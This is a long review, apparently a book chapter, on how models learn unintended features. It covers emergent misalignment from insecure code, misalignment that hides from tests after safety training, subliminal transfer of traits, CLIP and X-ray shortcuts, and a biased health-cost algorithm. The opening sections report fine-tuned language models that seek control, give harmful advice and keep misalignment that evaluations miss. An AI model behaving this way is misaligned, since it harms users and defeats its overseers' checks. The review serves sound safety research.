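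When the researchers presented the same code as material for a course on computer security, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the misbehaviour. A programmer who puts security holes in someone's software without telling them is careless or malicious, while one who writes the same code for a security class is helpful. In each setting, the model later behaved like the kind of person who would have given those answers. Inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, relies on the same effect.

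Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it give misaligned answers, as fine-tuning on bad code can. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

As with the bird names, the examples fit both a broad explanation and a narrow one, such as an assistant that is bad only at code. Some evidence suggests that training leads more easily to the broad one. Betley and colleagues cite a study of malicious medical advice in which a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger weight changes than a broadly misbehaving model to fit the training data equally well. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a finding that the broad solution is also more stable and has a lower loss.

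The paper on personas found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of internal directions, which existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and activating them in a model that had not been fine-tuned this way produced it. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misbehaviour. The Bayesian account predicts this increase, because bad answers on several subjects are hard to explain as a separate quirk in each.

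Other researchers explain the breadth of the misbehaviour without supposing that the model infers anything about character. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a proposal that networks store many features in overlapping form, so that strengthening one also strengthens others. On this view, some of the misbehaviour is a side effect of how the network stores features. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open, because each explanation has support from a different combination of models and data, and nobody has been able to test them against one another.

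Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that changing the judge or the cutoff can substantially change the misalignment rate for the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. This suggests that training does not simply switch on one fixed "evil" character.

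A model can also keep the broad conclusion when further training seems to have removed it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then did well on the usual tests for misalignment, but it still occasionally gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled the original code examples. In Bayesian terms, the later examples ruled out a speaker who is always malicious, but not one who is malicious only in certain settings.

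### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, unlike in the bird and code experiments, a reader can't see how the training data relates to the resulting behaviour, even with hindsight. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially.

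Results were similar for other animals and for trees, and for data made up of computer code or written reasoning. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's solutions to mathematics problems became misaligned, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with nothing objectionable in them. Neither people who read the data nor language models asked to look for the traits found any sign of them.

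The effect depended on the student's base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, states that the two base models must be the same or behave alike.

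Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that some training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any given inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η Jᵀ J d, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own shift is:

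d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. The inputs can be about anything, including topics unrelated to owls. If the student had started from different weights, J and d would belong to different networks and the argument would fail.

The theorem covers a single small step, and moving closer to the teacher overall does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not directly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

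In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal representation. Removing this vector while the teacher model generated its number sequences eliminated almost all of the preference's transfer to the student model, even though the instruction was still in place. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of its new preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it.

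This also explains why some traits do not pass to students. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors could make the original model prefer them. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, the vector had no such effect, and students did not learn the preference.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and six datasets for most conditions. They used LoRA, a common, low-compute method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. With Qwen2.5-7B and its standard instructions, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, depending on the size of the addition. When they deleted the standard instructions before asking about animals, the share was at most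 13.1%. The effect also vanished when they trained all of the model's weights, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any setting.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Blank and colleagues also failed to transfer preferences when they trained all the weights of three open models, but they regard the small set of added weights as part of the mechanism. Both findings make accidental transfer seem less likely than the first reports suggested, but the risk is not negligible because LoRA is widely used. Cloud and colleagues produced the effect in a small digit classifier, and they got consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

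### Whether the signal is in the data

The account's first claim, that the pattern is in the data, is only partly true of subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that much of the signal can be a simple statistic. In experiments on small models, the researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They replaced all the teacher's numbers with random draws from those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived. Anyone could have counted these frequencies in the data, and a student lowers its loss by learning them.

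But the connection between certain numbers and a love of dogs comes from the starting weights, not the data. In those weights, the same internal change happens to affect both. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether a model's steering vectors helped it predict the teacher's numbers. Vectors from Qwen lowered the loss on numbers that Qwen had produced, while vectors from OLMo, another model, raised it. The second claim can therefore be true for one model and false for another on the same data.

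Even a matching model can fit the numbers without acquiring the trait. Blank and colleagues trained some students with plain gradient descent and others with Adam, the more usual optimiser. Both groups reached a similarly low loss, but only the students trained with Adam acquired the trait. So the outcome depends on the starting weights and the training method as well as the data.

Networks of different designs can learn the invisible pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, but the teacher's numbers contain information about owls only for someone who has the right weights. The preference is better described as a side effect of learning the numbers than as something the student found in them. The internal change that causes the preference helps predict the data, so the preference is not quite a malfunction, but the data alone cannot explain it.

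The boundary is less clear for ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated sentences, and a student model was trained on the paraphrases. Two of the five preferences tested passed strongly to the student, though the researchers could not rule out slight differences in meaning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs. If a student with unrelated weights can learn the trait, some of the signal must be in the text itself, perhaps in tone or word choice that filters miss.

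Someone who inspects the training data might notice that one tag always accompanies factual questions, and might guess what 208 old bird names suggest. Inspection is not enough for the number sequences, because the same file changes one model and is harmless to another. Developers who train on text from other models also need to know which model wrote it, and whether that model and their own were derived from the same earlier model.

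## Measurements of features learned from unlabelled data

Most large models learn from unlabelled data before any fine-tuning. They can learn shortcuts at this stage even though there is no label for a cue to predict, because they can still predict or match parts of the data in ways people do not want. Theorists have also proved that unlabelled data alone cannot single out the features people intend. Researchers have to measure which features models extract.

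### Associations between words

A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically about 300, that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from the words that appear near the word in a large body of text, so words with similar contexts get similar lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) tested whether embeddings contain the associations that psychologists find in people. In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists time people as they sort words. Most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round.

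The team replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If A is a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones, the association of a word w is:

s(w) = average cosine(w, a) over A − average cosine(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

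Suppose s is 0.20 for "rose", 0.10 for "tulip", −0.05 for "moth" and −0.15 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.10, and the standard deviation of the four values is about 0.13, so d is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the team calculated how often randomly regrouping the target words would give a difference at least as large.

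Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a widely used embedding computed from 840 billion words of web text. For the association of 25 flowers, rather than 25 insects, with pleasant words, d was 1.50. It was 1.41 for the association of European American names, rather than African American ones, with pleasant words, and 1.81 for the association of male names with careers and female names with family. They found every human association they looked for.

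The embedding also reflected employment statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of its US workers who were women in 2015. The method therefore does not distinguish prejudices from accurate statistics, because both are regularities in how people write.

This is good evidence that ordinary text contains such patterns, although the team measured a finished embedding rather than counting the associations in the text itself. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), reports similar results for a different embedding computed from news articles. The two embeddings' gender associations for occupations had a correlation of 0.88, so the pattern does not depend on one program or one collection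 of text. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026), which dates from a 2019 workshop, describes separate embeddings for 99 countries and for the US states, computed from Twitter posts. Some of their gender biases correlated with statistics on inequality between men and women in the same places.

None of these studies shows that anyone came to harm. An embedding stores associations, which affect people only when a system uses them. As a thought experiment, the 2016 draft describes a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. Given the measured associations, replacing a European American name with an African American one would lower a review's score.

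### How BiLRP explains a similarity

Researchers who study words can list in advance the ones they want to compare. Images have no such ready-made parts, so it is harder to find out why a network represents two of them as similar. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method for explaining similarity scores computed by multiplying the corresponding numbers in two representations and adding the products.

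The method extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network from its output to its input:

1. Run both images through the network to get their representations.
2. Take one number in a representation and divide it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to it. Repeat this layer by layer until the pixels are reached.
3. Do the same for every other number in both representations.
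4. Combine the results for each pair of patches, one from each image.

The last step uses this formula:

contribution of patches i and j = Σₖ Rₖ(i) × R′ₖ(j)

Here Rₖ(i) is the part of the first image's k-th number that LRP assigns to patch i, and R′ₖ(j) is the corresponding part for patch j of the second image.

Suppose two X-rays each have only two patches, one showing printed letters and the other showing the lungs, and the network represents both X-rays as (4, 2). LRP assigns 3 of the 4 to the letters and 1 to the lungs, and it assigns all of the 2 to the lungs. The similarity is 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20. The pair of letters contributes 3 × 3 = 9, and the pair of lungs contributes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The remaining 6 comes from pairing the letters in one X-ray with the lungs in the other. The pair of letters therefore contributes the most to the similarity.

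BiLRP's main strength is that researchers don't have to suspect a particular cue beforehand, but its explanations are harder to verify. Eberle and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of network, the contributions add up exactly to the similarity score, but many other ways of dividing the score would also add up. The division depends on rules the researchers choose, including a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

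To check the method, they wrote a similarity rule whose correct explanation was known and trained a network to reproduce it exactly. They then compared BiLRP's explanations with the correct one and found that the extra weight on positive contributions improved the explanations. This test shows that the method can find the true reasons in a simple case, but it can't guarantee the same for a network whose reasons nobody knows.

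The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that LRP essentially replaces the network's calculations with a linear approximation around a reference input. LRP does not measure the effect of erasing the letters, which takes a separate experiment. A highlighted patch shows where the network responded, but not what it responded to. If the patch covers a face, the network may have detected a face, skin or a round shape. People still have to decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.

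### Printed marks on chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to examine several models trained without labels. The figures below come from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025.

One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-caption model CLIP trained further on medical scans and their captions. The team imitated the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which could show Covid-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which did show it. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the disease from PubMedCLIP's representations.

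On 140 test scans, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on infected and uninfected patients) was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly. But it wrongly reported Covid-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients from GitHub, whose scans came from many sources, as scans in real use would.

According to BiLRP, PubMedCLIP represented scans of infected patients as similar largely because of printed marks that appeared on both, rather than the lungs. LRP showed that the classifier counted the marks in the upper right corner of the NIH scans as evidence against Covid-19. The uninfected GitHub scans had different marks, so the classifier often misclassified them.

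The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from about ten errors on 25 scans. The true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 59% by the usual statistical methods. The team also did not rerun the classifier with the marks erased, so the evidence that the marks caused these errors comes from attribution and from how the representations grouped the scans by source.

The labelled data probably contributed to the errors too. Every infected patient's scan came from GitHub, so classifying all GitHub scans as Covid-19 and all NIH scans as negative would have scored 82% on the same test. Networks trained on labelled X-rays also learn cues that identify the hospital, and the team did not train one on these scans for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the problem came from learning without labels.

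### Trucks, fish and a repair

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested three general-purpose image models: CLIP itself, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone. Training SimCLR or Barlow Twins involves making two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and adjusting the network to represent the copies similarly.

The team trained simple classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a small text logo in the corner of each, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to the people holding the fish, CLIP mainly to faces and the other two to bodies.

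To see whether these cues mattered, the team added a similar logo to every truck photograph in the test set. They also tested the fish classifiers only on photographs that included people, and adjusted the balance between kinds of fish so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the kind. The table gives the accuracy of each model and of a network of the same design trained on labelled data.

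| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is stronger evidence than the X-ray case because the researchers changed the cue. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 of the 400 photographs. CLIP answered "garbage truck" in 55% of its errors on the photographs with logos, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

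The fish result is less clear. Every model, including the one trained with labels, scored lower on both subsets than on the full test, so the adjusted balance probably explains part of the drop. Only Barlow Twins did much worse with people than without them. The kinds of error are better evidence than the scores. In more than 70% of their errors, SimCLR and Barlow Twins chose one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels. That network had an advantage, because its labels had included these same kinds of truck and fish.

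The team then tried to repair CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. With five maps removed, accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ordinary trucks was 85.2%, about the same as before. With 20 removed, both accuracies fell to 81.2%, presumably because some of those maps also detected useful patterns.

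Removing the text-sensitive part of the model removed the error, which supports the explanation drawn from BiLRP. But the team tested this repair only on trucks, and the same change would damage a model meant to read road signs or product labels.

### Better images, more missed defects

In a factory, defects are rare and varied, so engineers often train a detector on photographs of sound products and have it flag anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of this type, D2Neighbors, which stores the photographs and compares each new one with them pixel by pixel:

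score(x) = soft minimum over j of ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here x is the new photograph, uⱼ is the j-th stored one, and the double bars mean the distance between them. The soft minimum gives most weight to the closest matches. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a defect.

LRP showed that most of the score came from the defects, but a sizeable part came from irrelevant fine detail, such as the grain of wood or the hairs of a toothbrush. The original software had shrunk each photograph by a crude method that kept this detail as noise. When the team switched to a better method that smoothed the noise away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Without the noise, every photograph was closer to the stored ones, and the scores of many defective products no longer reached the threshold.

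These figures are averages over five types of product, which the team chose from 15 because the detector had done well on them. A more sophisticated detector, PatchCore, had a similar problem. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred all the images, for training and in use, PatchCore scored 0.96 on the smoother photographs and D2Neighbors scored 0.93. A new threshold might also have caught some of the missed defects, if the factory had noticed that the images had changed.

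The account's second claim does not apply to D2Neighbors, which has no training loss to reduce. Fine detail affects its score because the formula includes every pixel, whether or not it helps to find defects.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives further evidence that a detector's design can matter more than its data. One detector, which also worked by pixel distance, correctly flagged pieces of wood with small holes, but mostly because of their stripes. When images have many pixels, the distances between different pairs of images become almost equal, and the detector measures little more than how far an image is from the average one. More photographs would not change this. Another detector, an autoencoder, compresses an image, reconstructs it and flags whatever it reconstructs badly.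 It correctly flagged a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but because of tiny details near the edge that it could not reproduce.

### The data or the learning method

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning method, which challenges explanations that blame only the datasets. Their evidence is strong for the anomaly detectors, which failed in different ways on photographs of the same products.

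The researchers suggest a plausible mechanism for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. If an angler stands in the middle of a photograph, two random crops will probably both contain part of the angler. The network can match the crops using the angler alone, so it gains little by learning to recognise the fish. The comparison between these models and CLIP is weaker evidence, because CLIP differs in both its training images and its training method.

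Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training two networks of the same design on the same 10 million images. One learned from captions, as CLIP does, and the other used DINO, a method that learns from images alone. They recognised ordinary objects about equally well, scoring 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet. But the caption-trained network represented images as similar when they contained similar objects or text, while the DINO network responded more to colour and style. The team then connected each network to a language model to answer questions about images. On questions that required reading text in an image, the system with the caption-trained network scored 47.5% and the other scored 40.0%. The two systems did about equally well on most other kinds of question.

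This shows that networks can learn different features from the same images, depending on how they are trained. However, only one of the networks had captions, which are also data. When Liu and colleagues kept the captions but used a loss that matches them to images differently, the average score fell only from 41.4% to 40.8%, so the captions seem to matter more than the exact loss.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found out why captions teach a network to read. They examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web that developers have used to train many such models. About 55% of the images contained text, and for a third of all the images, the caption repeated at least one word of that text. A network can match these images to their captions by reading, without recognising any object. The researchers then trained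 CLIP models by the same method on different parts of the collection. Those trained on captions that repeated the text in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to handle other tasks.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) found similar evidence about social associations. The study applied the effect size d from the word-embedding test to 131 CLIP models, using images as well as words. The models had 55 designs and were trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted how strong the associations were, while the design, the number of weights and the amount of data made no significant difference. Associations were weakest in models trained on a dataset whose compilers had replaced people's names with a generic word, although the study did not test whether this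 was the reason. They were strongest in models trained on data that another neural network had selected for quality, with values of d about 0.6 higher. The study covered only CLIP models, so it could not show how a different learning method would affect the associations.

These findings are compatible because each team varied something different. Reading text lowers the loss only if the method rewards matching images to captions and the captions repeat the text. The words are in the images whatever the method, so the account's first claim always holds, but whether its second claim holds depends on the method. Li and colleagues similarly found that invisible pixel patterns were useful to networks that learned from labels and much less useful to others. Explanations that mention only the dataset are therefore incomplete, and so, at least for CLIP, is the conclusion that the learning method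 is the main cause.

### One representation, many uses

Training a large model is expensive, so developers usually take an existing one and build a small classifier or a larger system on top of its representations. CLIP is part of many systems that generate images from text or answer questions about images. If its representations emphasise the wrong feature, each of these systems starts with the same weakness.

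The Covid-19 classifier shows how this happens. Its output for a new scan x can be written as:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ × similarity(x, xᵢ) + θ

The xᵢ are the training scans, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant θ. The classifier does not take the pixels as input. If two scans are similar mainly because of their printed marks, those marks affect the output through every term of the sum. Better labels can change the weights but cannot restore information about the lungs that the representation leaves out.

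A representation that contains the right information can still cause problems. A faint trace of the fish and a strong response to the person differ in what Hermann and colleagues call availability. The small classifier will tend to use the person if people appear more often with some fish than with others. If the unwanted feature is unrelated to the labels, it doesn't help the classifier predict them, so not every use of a flawed model goes wrong.

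*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls such shared models a "single point of failure". It attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP, from which PubMedCLIP was derived. This is probably right, since both models respond to text, but PubMedCLIP's own training on captioned scans may have strengthened that reliance.

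Weaknesses can also pass from one model to another when the first is used to select the second's training data. The compilers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. Lin and colleagues found that images containing text had an average score of 0.336, which dropped to 0.297 when they painted over the text. Painting over random areas of similar size lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favoured pairs in which the caption repeated the text in the image. OpenCLIP, a later model trained on the filtered collection, responded to text even more strongly than the CLIP model that had selected its data.

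## Field studies, audits and incident records of systems in use

The experiments described so far show what models can learn, but evidence of harm has to come from systems that people use or plan to use. Researchers can gather this evidence by testing a model at sites that supplied none of its training data, analysing a live system's records, auditing a system with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, or collecting reports of failures.

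### Testing X-ray models at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

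The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network also scored higher on the mixture than on either part alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH). Knowing the hospital helps in the mixture because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

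A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

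These results show that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
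|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the two hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. This strongly supports the claim that trained models use such a pattern, and the evidence comes from real medical images with a cue that nobody planted. The losses in Indiana are less certain than the gains at the other two hospitals, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The plausible range for the lowest score, 0.641, is 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps with the range for the balanced set.

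A model can also do worse at a new hospital without having learned a shortcut. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. But a network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH's own images, so those images were probably harder to classify, or their labels less reliable. The labels also had different meanings, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned possible pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in two of the five comparisons they made with the original data.

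A good result at a new hospital also doesn't rule out a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network could learn to detect the tube, and it might score well at every hospital that uses this treatment. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated and have no tube. Like the asthma rule, this cue reflects what doctors have already done.

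A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The emergency department's images were stored with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

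### Shortcuts in Covid-19 detectors

The Covid-19 pandemic made these conditions more extreme. Researchers quickly built detectors from the few X-rays of infected patients they could find, and often took the X-rays of uninfected patients from other collections. Joseph Janizek, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this "worst-case confounding" because a model can succeed by recognising the dataset without learning anything about the disease. The test of PubMedCLIP, the model trained on captioned medical scans, imitated this situation.

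In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, made hundreds of slightly different versions, and tested these on thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on new datasets. Methods for explaining their outputs highlighted arrows, printed text and the corners of the images, where there is no lung tissue.

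Like BiLRP, these methods cannot prove what caused an answer, but their results here are consistent with the drop in performance, and the two together are stronger evidence of a shortcut than either alone. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at other hospitals is not enough, because some shortcuts may work there too.

We have little evidence that these detectors harmed patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports that several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for treatment or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test.

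Later studies give mixed evidence about how common the problem still is. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Covid-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year later than the first, so the drop could be due to a shortcut or to changes in the patients, the virus or its treatment. In contrast, *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.995 for a pneumonia model and 0.984 on a second group of patients.

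*COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) pooled scans of 87,231 patients from 19 countries. Its model found more than 98% of Covid-19 cases in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a collection and tests it on the rest. Using scans from many sources can weaken a shortcut, but only if the sources have similar rates of disease. If some sources supplied scans mostly from infected patients, a model could score well in cross-validation by recognising the source, as the networks of Zech and colleagues did.

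### A live system that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs receive extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which affected millions of people. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, its inputs came from a patient's insurance claims over the previous year and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The software used these to predict how much the patient's care would cost in future.

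The software used predicted cost as a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile, while those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could join with input from their doctor. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

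This happened because US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are. If care costs $2,000 a year for each of a white patient's chronic illnesses and $1,600 for each of a Black patient's, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to four illnesses in the white patient and five in the Black patient. In this example, a 20% gap in spending produces a 25% gap in illness at the same predicted cost, close to the 26% that Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

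Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that their share would have been 46.5% if Black and white patients at the threshold had been equally ill. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores (*Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, Becker's Hospital Review).

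The mistake here differs from the one in the X-ray networks. Those networks had roughly the right target, pneumonia, but predicted it partly from an irrelevant input. The health-care program may have used only relevant inputs, but its target was wrong. The difference affects how people can find the problem and what they can do about it:

- Testing at a new hospital can expose a spurious input, because the correlation may fail there. It would not expose a bad target wherever the same inequality in spending exists, since the program would go on predicting costs well. To find the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the scores with a different measure, the patients' actual illnesses.
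- Removing a spurious input can help. Removing inputs from the health-care program would not, as long as those that remained still predicted spending.
- More data of the same kind would only make the prediction of costs more accurate.

Changing the target did help. NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation, reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers added a patient's likely number of chronic illnesses to what the model had to predict. This supports their explanation, because only the target changed and the patients stayed the same. The asthma rule also came partly from a badly chosen target.

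Of the field studies described here, this one comes closest to supporting all four claims of the account. The gap in spending was in the data, and reproducing it lowered the error because spending was the target. The comparison with illness showed that the scores did reproduce the gap, and patients missed out on help that the programme existed to provide. The study measured who got places, not what happened to their health afterwards, and the figure of 46.5% is a calculation of what a fairer selection would have done. The software predicted spending, as its designers intended, so it would be misleading to call what it learned a "spurious correlation". The designers' mistake was to choose spending, which was a poor substitute for what hospitals needed.

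### Audits with matched inputs

Patients differ in many ways, so comparing groups does not always show what a model responded to. An audit with matched inputs avoids this problem by changing only one thing between them. Sociolinguists have long used this design in the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise technique for language models, without mentioning race in the prompts. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because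 speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things.

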